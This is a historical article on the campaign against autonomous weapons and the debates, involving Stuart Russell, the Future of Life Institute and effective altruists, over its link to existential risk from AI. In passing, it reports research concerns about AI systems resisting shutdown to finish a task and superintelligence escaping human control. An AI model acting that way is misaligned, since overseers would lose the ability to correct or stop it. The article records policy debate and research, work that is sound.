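# The campaign against autonomous weapons and its links to advocacy on existential risk from AI

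## 2013 to 2017: how AI researchers came to campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not count, because a person still chooses what it hits. Stop Killer Robots (originally the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots), a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, has sought a treaty on these weapons since 2013, and a large group of AI researchers has also campaigned for one since 2015. The researchers' leading figure is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Their main institutional backer is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI.

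FLI's wider concern is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk is a looser term for harm on a very large scale, such as a nuclear war, whether or not humanity would recover. In the 2010s, people who worried about such risks from AI were thinking of future systems, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. They feared loss of control, meaning that people could no longer predict, correct or stop what AI systems do. They also feared an AI arms race, in which each side speeds up development or deployment at the expense of caution because it fears falling behind. A quadcopter that uses face recognition to find and attack people needs neither AGI nor superintelligence, so it is not obvious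 why an institute worried about extinction would endorse a campaign against such weapons.

The main diplomatic venue has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one member can block a proposal. Autonomous weapons came up at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. That November, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the CCW's members agreed to discuss them, and they held a first informal meeting of experts in May 2014. The campaigners wanted a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that, unlike a declaration or code of conduct, binds the states that join it.

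### An email from Human Rights Watch

Russell came to the subject through Human Rights Watch, whose staff coordinated the new coalition. He belonged to its Northern California committee and had worked for more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. In February 2013 the organisation emailed him to ask for his support. He recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that it raised the prospect of robots shooting children playing with toy guns, and warned that robots would lack the compassion that can hold a soldier back. This confused him, since the organisation had spent four decades documenting atrocities by humans. He replied that computer scientists might start with a professional code of conduct, something like a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

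Russell told the story differently a year later, in an interview with Zeta Alpha (2023) at a conference on military AI in The Hague. He said that the claim that robots could not tell civilians from combatants was "sort of an insult" to an AI researcher, who would expect to solve that problem. In this version, he then thought about where the technology was heading, pictured swarms of tiny drones, and wrote back that he disagreed with the argument but supported a ban, because these would become weapons of mass destruction. Both versions could be true if Russell replied twice. But the 2022 essay dates his thinking about mass destruction to 2015, when he was preparing a UN talk, two years after the email. Both accounts are recollections from long afterwards, but the essay is more exact about the sequence, so 2015 is the safer date for what became his main argument.

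### The letter of January 2015

From 2 to 4 January 2015, FLI gathered researchers, executives and donors in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn attended. The organisers also invited Heather Roff, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), to speak on autonomous weapons. ICRAC had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In its notice *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), the campaign introduced FLI to disarmament campaigners as a volunteer-run body that works "to mitigate existential risks to humanity", and welcomed its interest.

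The open letter that followed the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and does not mention weapons. Its signatories included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known theorists of superintelligence, as well as Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales. More than 4,000 people had signed by 18 January and more than 8,000 by early 2016. On 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research grants.

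In January 2015, FLI treated autonomous weapons as a research topic. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the paper attached to the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) list them among the short-term problems of law and ethics, between machine ethics and privacy. They ask whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, whether a ban could define autonomy precisely enough and be enforced, and whether the weapons might start accidental wars or become the favoured tool of oppressors and terrorists. They answer none of these questions, and also ask how armies should fit the weapons into the chain of command if they turn out to be lawful.

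The paper discusses superintelligence separately, in its half on long-term priorities. That half deals with systems that might resist a shutdown because it would keep them from finishing their task, and it does not mention weapons. One phrase, "meaningful human control", appears in both halves. Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) credits the term to Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36, who meant the kind of human involvement that the use of force should retain. Russell and colleagues apply it to weapons platforms and then, in the long-term half, to very general and capable AI. The shared phrase is not yet an argument connecting the two issues, but the disarmers' central term had entered the literature on loss of control.

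### Russell in Geneva

In April 2015 Russell addressed the CCW's second meeting of experts. According to his 2022 account, he had to explain what autonomy means, judge whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh their advantages against their dangers.

He used a chess program to explain autonomy. People write the program, but they do not choose its moves. The game soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and the program works out from those positions which pieces to take. An autonomous weapon has the same kind of autonomy because it acts on what its camera picks up, which its operator could not have known at launch. Autonomy in this sense does not require self-awareness or ill will.

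*Report on Activities* (Wareham 2015), the coalition's record of the meeting, says Russell told the diplomats that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and should not hold up an agreement, but other statements that week suggested otherwise. France found meaningful human control too vague, and India said that its doubts had deepened. On the Tuesday morning the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the meeting that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already existed. That afternoon Britain said that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". The chess program explains what autonomy is, but a treaty also has to specify how much of it to allow. Paul Scharre, who had worked on US policy on these weapons at the Pentagon and sat on the same panel as Russell, later described this difficulty in the 2018 Future of Life Institute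 podcast. If a commander has spotted a tank and fires a missile that looks for it for one minute within one kilometre, the commander has chosen the target. If the missile searches a thousand kilometres for eight hours, the commander has not. There is no obvious distance or time between these at which the human stops choosing.

Russell disagreed with his allies about how soon autonomous weapons would be feasible. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel peace laureates had estimated 20 to 30 years, but his colleagues in robotics told him 18 months at most. He pointed out that quadcopters and other mobile platforms were on sale, and that the software in self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles in video. Programs that played multiplayer video games made tactical decisions of roughly the kind required, and remotely piloted drones already carried missiles and guns. A weapon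 also has an easier task than a self-driving car, which must not make mistakes. Russell thought a weapon that works 80% of the time would be good enough for an army, because it could always send three. If their failures are independent, all three fail in fewer than one case in a hundred.

Russell presented the dangers as a matter of self-interest, because he doubted that governments that distrust each other's morality and honour would be moved by appeals to either. He asked them to consider where the technology would end up. Without a human on board, a lethal machine can be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and kill at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Since none needs a supervisor, one person could release them all at once, and the number of soldiers or pilots would no longer limit the number of dead. Russell called the result "cheap,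 selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He thought that the United States had accepted the same reasoning in 1969, when Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. The appeal failed with its intended audience. By his own account, the talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but unpopular with the Americans and the British, who he suspected wanted to keep their military lead.

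A report from that week describes the talk slightly differently. The New Atlantis (2015), whose correspondent also spoke at the meeting for ICRAC and so was not neutral, mentions the small drones and a gram of shaped explosive that could pierce a skull, but no container. Russell also asked the delegates where the arms race would end and whether, given "long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", anyone should begin by arming it. The 2022 essay omits that question. In the same week the Chinese delegation called autonomous weapons a threat to humanity and, The New Atlantis reports, cited warnings by Russell and Stephen Hawking about superintelligent AI escaping human control. So at least one speaker and one government connected autonomous weapons with loss of control in 2015, three months before the campaign's best-known letter.

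Russell came to think that the coalition had made a "strategic mistake" in stressing accidental attacks on civilians. That concern had helped to start talks at the CCW, but it also let the United States and Britain reply that better software would identify targets more accurately and so spare civilians. Their reply depends on armies using autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more parties used them, more often and against other targets, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improved, and a debate about accuracy would leave out the change in the balance of power. Advances in computer vision also weaken objections based on poor accuracy, but not those based on the scale of use.

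### The letter of July 2015

After Geneva, the researchers who favoured a treaty concluded that presentations would not be enough. Russell had made the case in an article in *Nature*, which grew into an open letter. An NPR interview with Russell, carried by GBH (2015), calls the letter his idea, while *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), written for FLI, credits Walsh with taking the lead. The two men announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. FLI helped to organise the letter, hosted the text and verified the signatures.

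The four-paragraph *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories hold that autonomous weapons are feasible "within years, not decades". They grant that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but argue that this would make it easier to go to war. Their main argument is that if any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" and the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare or costly materials, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories add that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, have no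 wish to build weapons, and do not want others to tarnish their field by doing so and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits.

The letter offers no evidence that one power's first step would lead to a race, and it does not define what makes a weapon offensive. It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or the control of AI in general, and it uses "AI arms race" to mean a race to build weapons.

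Many of the signatories had also signed in January, among them Hawking, Musk, Walsh, LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In FLI's launch notice, *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counts 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics societies among the signatories. Totals differ because people kept signing for years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) has an early copy of the letter with figures already higher than those in the launch notice.

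| Date of count | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers, over 11,000 others | Tegmark |
| 2015, after the launch | 2,981 researchers, 17,190 others | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| March 2017 | over 20,000 in all | Conn |
| 2022 | 4,667 researchers, nearly 27,000 others | Issues in Science and Technology |
| 2024 or later | 34,378 in all | Future of Life Institute |

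Signing this letter did not imply a belief in existential risk from AI, as Walsh's case shows most clearly. He told FLI in 2017 that "stupid AI" alarmed him because armies were about to field systems that could not tell combatants from civilians. In 2018 he said that machines as intelligent as people were 50 or 100 years away and were not what worried him. He therefore kept arguing that autonomous weapons were dangerous because they were incompetent, an argument Russell had come to regard as a mistake. Walsh did, however, expect competent weapons to be terrible in their own way later.

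FLI, though, presented the letter alongside its work on advanced AI. Its summer newsletter (Future of Life Institute, 2015) reports the letter directly below the award of $7 million to 37 AI safety research teams, most of which was funded by the gift that followed the January letter.

### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought researchers and executives to Asilomar, in California, to agree on principles for AI. They adopted 23, including "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drew up a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying attendees, had small groups rework it at the meeting, and then polled everyone on each version of each principle. At least 90% of participants supported each principle on the final list. FLI gives no separate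 figure for the principle on weapons, and the poll measured only the views of people who attended its conference.

Researchers who agreed on the sentence did not agree on what it required. Dan Weld of the University of Washington hoped that no race would happen but complained to Conn that the principle had no "operational form". A race involves at least two sides, and each can blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate. Bart Selman of Cornell thought that whether states *could* avoid a race was a much harder question than whether they should.

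FLI kept this principle separate from another on the list, "race avoidance", which concerned companies competing to create advanced AI. Some participants did not make this distinction. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville told Conn that an AI arms race was "likely to lead to an existential catastrophe for humanity". Weld, like Yampolskiy, accepted the principle on weapons, but he objected to one that warned against assuming limits on future AI because he thought it distracted from nearer problems. He feared a terrorist who programs an AI system to kill all Americans more than a system that decides to do so on its own.

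### Slaughterbots

By then, newspapers were illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. Russell thought the image made readers take the weapons for science fiction. He also thought it made them believe the danger was Skynet, the fictional network that becomes conscious, comes to hate humans and tries to kill them. He had already objected to the image in Geneva in 2015, when he told diplomats that such a robot would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build.

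In response, he made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in 2017 with the effects company Space Digital and money from FLI. In one strand, the head of an arms manufacturer presents a tiny quadcopter to an audience as a device for selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers use such machines against the US Congress and against university students in several countries. The film closes with an appeal from Russell, who warns that "the window to act is closing fast". As Common Dreams (2017) reported, he and FLI screened it in Geneva that November at an event the coalition held during a week of CCW talks.

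Most of what is known about the film's reception comes from Russell. It soon had millions of views, CNN called it the most nightmarish film of the year, and many of his colleagues in AI thought its fictional sales pitch was real. The press gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator with stills from the film. The Russian ambassador asked angrily why the meeting was discussing science fiction, since such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Russell often answers this by citing the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone, but he is inconsistent about when the manufacturer revealed it. His essay says it was earlier in 2017, while in a 2023 interview he said it was three weeks after the screening. A separate dispute soon began over whether swarms like those in the film were feasible. The talks that week ended with a report recommending further discussion.

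### What the issue offered people worried about AI

Campaigners could warn about autonomous weapons by pointing to parts already on sale, whereas superintelligence was a system that nobody had built and many researchers then thought remote. The harm from the weapons was easy to picture, governments had a forum in which to discuss it, and the argument did not depend on machines having wishes. Russell made that last point with his chess program and his film. That point allowed people who thought Skynet absurd to join a campaign with people who feared something more serious than Skynet. The host of FLI's 2018 podcast assured listeners in the introduction that nobody expected the Terminator and that most signatories of a recent pledge against the weapons worried least about malicious AI.

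That advantage is clearer in hindsight than in the reasons people gave in 2015. Russell told NPR that the idea of robots hunting people was "repulsive" and might turn the public against AI research. In Geneva he said that the field risked its reputation by staying silent. The July letter added the danger of an arms race. Only the remark about arming a technology that people might fail to control connects the weapons to the longer-term fear, and it comes from the talk, not the letter.

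Other explanations came later. Russell's account of a deliberate appeal to national self-interest dates from 2022, though the argument may well go back to the talk. A Future of Life Institute position paper, issued after the campaign had begun, treats the governance of these weapons as a high priority for AI policy, partly because it would strengthen society's capacity to restrain arms races. On that view, a weapons treaty would matter for AI well beyond the battlefield, a claim the July 2015 letter had not made.

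## 2017 to 2022: the dispute over whether the campaign helped or distracted

In an August 2017 letter, Elon Musk and more than 100 experts warned the members of the CCW that autonomous weapons threatened to become "the third revolution in warfare". The letter started an argument among people already worried about extinction over whether opposing these weapons was worth effort that could go to other causes. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good. Its members increasingly ranked advanced AI among the most pressing problems.

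Zach Freitas-Groff, in *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?* (2017), thought the campaign might help reduce the risk from advanced AI. He reasoned that if a machine smarter than people would be dangerous, keeping lethal weapons away from it mattered a great deal, and that public pressure might move governments where expert letters could not. About a week later, Kyle Bogosian urged effective altruists to stay out of the campaign in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017). He argued that a superintelligence could hack, manipulate people or build its own robots, so a ban on arming machines would hardly slow it down.

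### Bogosian's case against the campaign

Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit, and disclosed that he was starting a research proposal for the US Army Research Office. He used artillery as an example in answering the moral objection to machines that kill. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates, and a gun crew shoots. Nobody in that chain deliberates about whether the killing is right, and when a strike goes wrong, the blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were bad. He saw no reason why the same could not be true of a machine and its engineers.

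Bogosian then disputed the claim, made in the July 2015 letter, that governments will go to war more readily if they risk no soldiers. If half of the dead in a typical war are civilians, fully automating armies would halve the deaths in each war, so wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If civilians make up three-quarters of the dead, an increase of more than a third would be enough. Bogosian thought even that unlikely, though his own figures for the civilian share in recent wars ranged from 0.3% in the Falklands to around 80% in Kosovo.

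Remote control could also deliver the savings that the calculation attributes to autonomy. One commenter on the 2017 post argued that weapons requiring a person to approve each kill would bring nearly all the benefit, without the risk of machines on opposing sides starting a war by mistake. Bogosian had noticed the overlap but concluded that if sparing soldiers makes governments readier to fight, remotely piloted vehicles have the same effect, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave those vehicles in service.

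He also saw military AI as a good place to improve safety. He argued that people would demand no less reliability from machines built to kill than from any other technology, and that standards developed under that scrutiny could spread to civilian systems. He therefore wanted researchers to lobby for testing and safety standards. In a later, longer discussion, he allowed that even a failed attempt at a ban might lead armies to adopt stricter standards, but thought that asking for the standards directly would achieve more. He added that a campaign for a ban could distract people from legal and technical work the weapons would require anyway.

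By then Bogosian had also argued that the campaign would weaken Western democracies more than China or Russia, because it mainly influenced public opinion in those democracies. He cited Google, which left Project Maven after its employees protested. Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to supply targeting data for strikes under human oversight. He thought China and Russia would have less reason to accept a treaty if they could see their rivals holding back. The Maven case does show that people also objected to a system that was not an autonomous weapon. But Bogosian offered no evidence that the campaign, rather than a wider dislike of military work, had caused the protest, or that Google's departure had changed the military balance.

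He conceded that autonomous weapons could lead to an arms race in AI, which would be costly and would probably raise the risk from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He weighed this against the benefits of faster progress and the fact that universities and companies, not armies, were then doing the leading research. He also doubted that activism could stop a race over weapons that states considered vital. So he agreed with FLI that autonomous weapons could have the effect it feared most, but disagreed about how large that effect would be and whether campaigners could do anything about it.

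Bogosian changed his mind about the risk that robot armies would make dictatorship easier. Lee Sharkey and Geoffrey Miller both raised this objection in 2017, arguing that rulers would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on their own people. Bogosian replied that this was too speculative to plan around. He later argued that critics should focus on who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle instead of on accidents and moral dilemmas, and he supported a rule that the weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. A commenter who was apparently Freitas-Groff also wrote that replies like Bogosian's had moved him somewhat away from his original position.

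### Aguirre's figures and the feasibility of mass attacks

FLI's fullest answer came in November 2020 from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of its co-founders. He had gathered that parts of the effective altruism movement were sceptical, but had not yet seen Bogosian's posts. His *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) gave three reasons for concern: governing these weapons would provide practice and a precedent for governing AGI, some of them were weapons of mass destruction, and they made major war more likely. Aguirre accepted automated defences against missiles and wanted small weapons that hunt people to be banned first.

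Aguirre counted a weapon as one of mass destruction if one person could use it to kill many people without an army's support. He estimated that a factory could make small armed drones for about $100 each. If half of them killed someone, each death would cost $200, which he doubled to cover delivery. At $400 a death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A 100-kiloton nuclear strike on San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people, and the warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and took billions to develop. Drones would kill as many people for $80 million.

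A long critical reply followed, evidently by Bogosian, since its writer refers to his earlier posts. He argued that a $100 drone flies about 100 metres, while consumer models that fly between one and eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. An armed drone would also have to carry explosives and a computer. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from a single container would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. By then the explosions would have alerted people, and most would be indoors or in vehicles anyway. Cities that expected such attacks could cover pavements or install defences that shoot drones down. He also argued that only an industrial power could build hundreds of thousands of these drones.

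The objections do not all damage Aguirre's estimate equally. The table changes his assumptions one at a time and keeps his doubling for delivery.

| Price of a drone | Share that kill | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre) | 50% | $400 | $40 million | 200,000 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $4,000 | $400 million | 200,000 |
| $100 | 1% | $20,000 | $2 billion | 10 million |

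Even at ten times the price, many states could afford the weapon. A low success rate weakens the argument more, because it multiplies the number of drones needed as well as the total cost, and Aguirre gave no evidence for his figure of one half. Aguirre replied that Bogosian had assumed that defences would improve while weapons would not, and that every vulnerable place would be protected. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better weapons should imagine better defences too, but neither could say which would improve faster.

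FLI had already had a version of this argument. In December 2017 Paul Scharre, in an article excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (2017), called *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found questionable or fanciful: governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defences would exist, governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered him point by point. In his final reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre attributed the disagreement largely to sociology and politics, since both sides agreed on what was technically feasible. But he also noted that several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks with drones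 in the preceding weeks.

The two sides partly agreed about terrorism. Bogosian thought it unrealistic that an army would build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists. Aguirre agreed that smaller states were the greater danger for attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, but added that manufacturers export weapons and that buyers pass them on. In FLI's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell said that an attack that wiped out a city could happen only if governments allowed large-scale manufacturing, so they should control the hardware much as they control the ingredients of chemical weapons. He accepted Bogosian's point about industrial limits and used it to argue for a treaty. Such controls address mass production by arms companies, but do little about the homemade attacks with 20 or 30 drones that Russell also expected.

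### Lives saved and the risk of nuclear war

Aguirre thought the danger of a major war outweighed any soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons might save. By his figures, a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year, and estimates of its probability over the next few decades ranged from about 0.5% to 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 and 150 million.

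Bogosian supplied numbers for the other side. Wars involving states were killing 87,000 people a year. If automation cut that by 25%, it would save 21,750 lives a year, or about 650,000 over 30 years. Dividing the lives saved by the deaths in a nuclear war gives the rise in probability that would cancel the benefit:

650,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016, or about 0.016 percentage points.

If a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people, raising its probability from 10% to 10.016% would cancel out all the lives saved by automation. Aguirre's increase of a tenth, from 10% to 11%, would cause 40 million expected deaths, about 60 times the number of lives saved. The added deaths and the lives saved are roughly equal only at the bottom of his range, where the probability of war is 0.5% and a war kills a billion people. After working through the figures, Bogosian accepted that the risk of escalation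 to nuclear war was "much more important than some of these direct impacts".

None of this shows that autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely. Aguirre assumed the rise of a tenth, and the same arithmetic would favour the weapons just as heavily if they made nuclear war slightly less likely. Bogosian thought they might, because a government that has lost machines can accept compensation and back down, whereas one that has lost soldiers faces pressure to retaliate. Aguirre expected the opposite, because the weapons would be cheap to use and hard to trace, and fighting between machines could move too fast for the people in charge to control. Bogosian asked how governments could see the weapons as safe to use if they were so likely to cause escalation, and added that doubt about who had attacked might delay retaliation. Both effects could occur, since a weapon that is safe for the person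 who launches it can still start a crisis. But both men were reasoning about hypothetical crises, and both thought that people had a poor record of predicting what new weapons would do. Aguirre therefore favoured precaution, while Bogosian wanted the claims about escalation checked more carefully.

### A rehearsal for governing AGI

Aguirre had put the precedent argument first and called it particularly important to FLI. He wrote that autonomous weapons and AGI both invite races between rivals who keep secrets from each other, and that in both cases the danger comes first from incompetent systems and later from competent ones. He argued that bodies such as the OECD, whose mostly rich member countries had adopted AI principles in 2019, tended to leave out military matters to make agreement easier. They therefore got no practice in handling the conflicts of national interest that would dominate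 a race to AGI. Negotiations on autonomous weapons would provide that practice on a favourable subject, because the weapons were unpopular and few companies yet profited from them. He said the principle against an arms race in such weapons had scored higher than any other in the Asilomar poll.

Emilia Javorsky, who led FLI's advocacy on the issue, stated the argument more strongly in the 2021 podcast. She said that if people could not agree that AI should not kill on the basis of sensor data, "we are completely toast" in pursuing a good future with AI. On this view, the weapons are a test that humanity must pass. But governments might fail to agree because the weapons are useful to them, and that failure would not show how they would treat an AI system that nobody could control.

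Scharre defended a weaker version in FLI's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). He considered the stakes "certainly not existential", unless someone gave autonomous systems a role in nuclear launch decisions. But he thought agreeing on almost any limit would be worthwhile for people worried about later AI, because diplomats, scientists and officers would build "institutional muscle memory" and get to know one another. Stop Killer Robots had itself grown out of the networks that won bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

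One commenter pointed out a gap in Aguirre's argument that avoiding an arms race would set a precedent by recognising that cooperation serves each side's interests. In many arms races, the sides already know this, but each still arms because it does better by arming whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They lack a way to make cooperation hold. Aguirre replied that he had written unclearly and had not meant to imply otherwise.

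Verification would be hard to build for autonomous weapons. Russell accepted in 2021 that a treaty without it might not serve American interests, and he ruled out inspecting software, because an update could turn a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. He proposed two physical safeguards instead. Manufacturers would keep the firing circuit separate from any onboard computer, so that only a remote signal could trigger it, and states would have to keep enough human control stations for the number of weapons they owned. Inspectors who found 100 million drones and five stations would know that people could not be choosing the targets. These proposals contribute to arms control, but they depend on counting objects, and it is unclear how much would carry over to AGI, which is software.

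Bogosian objected that a ban would teach the wrong lesson, since he thought the aim for AGI was safe and responsible development, and a prohibition offers little practice in that. He asked what the 1997 Ottawa Treaty against landmines had taught anyone about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention as a model, and argued that engineers could still practise on non-lethal systems and defences. However, as Russell himself pointed out, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention. The convention does support the claim that states can renounce a whole class of weapon while civilian research flourishes, but it is a much weaker guide to getting rivals to comply.

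The dispute also concerned who would build AGI. In the discussion of Aguirre's post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place, a critic whom Aguirre addresses as Ben estimated at least a 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services. A treaty about warfare seemed poorly suited to that case. Aguirre conceded that if AGI emerged firmly in the private sector, with armies and governments secondary, the weapons talks would be less relevant as a precedent and work at places like the OECD much more relevant. He still wanted to prepare for both possibilities. Private companies have since built the leading models, which makes his concession more important.

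### Influence, trust and attention

Some opponents told Aguirre that the campaign was a liability for people who wanted governments to act on other risks, because antagonising the US military might lose FLI influence over matters more important than drones. Aguirre, who did not name these opponents, called their view "terribly misguided". He argued that limits on autonomous weapons would serve American security, and that military planners were in danger of missing this because they heard too little from AI experts. He added that the US government and armed forces contain many people with different interests, so a quarrel with some would not necessarily end FLI's influence with the rest.

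Neither side gave an example of influence gained or lost through the campaign. Russell recalled that his 2015 speech made him unpopular with the American and British delegations, which lends some support to the worry about losing influence, but being unpopular in one negotiation does not mean being excluded from later ones. Opposing the weapons also did not have to mean opposing all defence work. One commenter cited a survey in which AI researchers were fairly positive about working for the Pentagon. Another replied that the survey had no question about autonomous weapons, and that few researchers objected to taking defence money for humanitarian research.

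A second LessWrong critic, whom Aguirre addresses as Oliver, worried more about trust. He argued that people who call for a badly designed rule on weapons will find it harder to win support for rules on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had seen viral films and strong rhetoric from FLI, but no proposal that seemed both feasible and useful. Ben was also unimpressed by the idea of requiring a human in the loop, since someone in an office could press "confirm" every time without understanding the decision. Aguirre answered that armies would have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not FLI took part, and that a treaty would make better policies possible. That is a good reason to take part, but it does not meet the demand for a detailed proposal. Aguirre did point to a set of ideas from a meeting of experts with very different views.

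People more concerned about autonomous weapons had the opposite complaint, that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from machines armies were already acquiring. Dan Weld had made a broader version of this complaint at Asilomar. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that the weapons have recently received comparatively little attention beside superintelligent AGI, even though the danger is nearer and rests on fewer assumptions about future technology. They write that machines are already replacing soldiers in many roles, which makes it politically easier to start a war. Campaigners had long tried to keep the two subjects apart. In *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry*, Project Ploughshares quotes Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, then the head of Stop Killer Robots, as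 saying that the worry was conventional weapons that were gaining autonomy, not "terminator robots" about to take over the world.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues only partly agree with the campaign, however. In their conference slides, they argue that a full ban is no longer attainable because too many autonomous weapons exist and they are too useful. States tend to ban weapons that are both inhumane and ineffective, and the group thinks autonomous weapons are not inherently either. It favours limits on use, development and the degree of autonomy. The group's follow-up, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), focuses on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and warns of escalation, unreliability in unfamiliar settings and weaker human oversight.

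### What a funder concluded

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on where to give, examined the question in its 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. Its researcher Christian Ruhl agreed with Aguirre that the weapons mattered for the long-term future. He called them a "threat multiplier" that could make great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with AGI more likely. He also considered the subject neglected, because the largest organisations worked mainly on humanitarian harm and left questions such as nuclear stability to a few poorly funded researchers.

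Yet Ruhl advised donors against funding the campaign's central demand. He recommended that they pay for research on strategic risks and for confidence-building measures, which are modest steps rival states take to avoid misreading each other. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), the version he posted for effective altruists, he again recommended working with the key states over broad multilateral talks. Aguirre had written that measures short of an international agreement were unlikely to make much difference. Ruhl thought such measures had a track record with militarily useful technology and a ban was not the most tractable option. Russell's experience in Geneva fits Ruhl's view better than Aguirre's, because Russell won over governments with little to lose but not those with the most advanced forces.

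Founders Pledge lists another study by Ruhl, on guardrails for military AI, dated October 2023. Founders Pledge's later grants still favored talks among powerful states but extended well beyond weapons. According to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), one grant supported expert dialogue on AI and biosecurity and on advanced AI, including the risks from AI agents and AGI, and another gave the Pacific Forum $250,000 to start talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons and catastrophic risk.

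## 2018 to early 2026: which methods carried over to campaigns on advanced AI

Effective altruists argued mostly about whether the campaign could win a treaty. In 2018 AI researchers also began pressuring universities and companies, which could change course without waiting for the CCW's members to reach consensus.

### A boycott, a protest and a pledge

In March 2018 Toby Walsh learned that KAIST, a South Korean technical university, planned to open an AI weapons laboratory with a major arms company. He led a boycott, which more than 50 researchers from 30 countries joined. Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, identifies the company as Hanwha Systems and writes that the signatories refused to collaborate with any part of KAIST. Davey (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reports that within a week the university agreed not to do research "counter to human dignity including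 autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Belfield describes KAIST's statement as a clarification, so the university may never have planned to build such weapons, and it is unclear what it gave up.

Google's employees put similar pressure on their own company that spring. More than 3,100 of them signed a letter against Project Maven because they feared that the military could later use the project's image-analysis technology to fly drones or launch weapons. FLI did not organise the protest, but it publicised it and pointed readers to a related letter by the Tech Workers Coalition. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. In August Google's staff protested again, this time over a censored search engine for China, and two of them wrote that opposing one project after another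 was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

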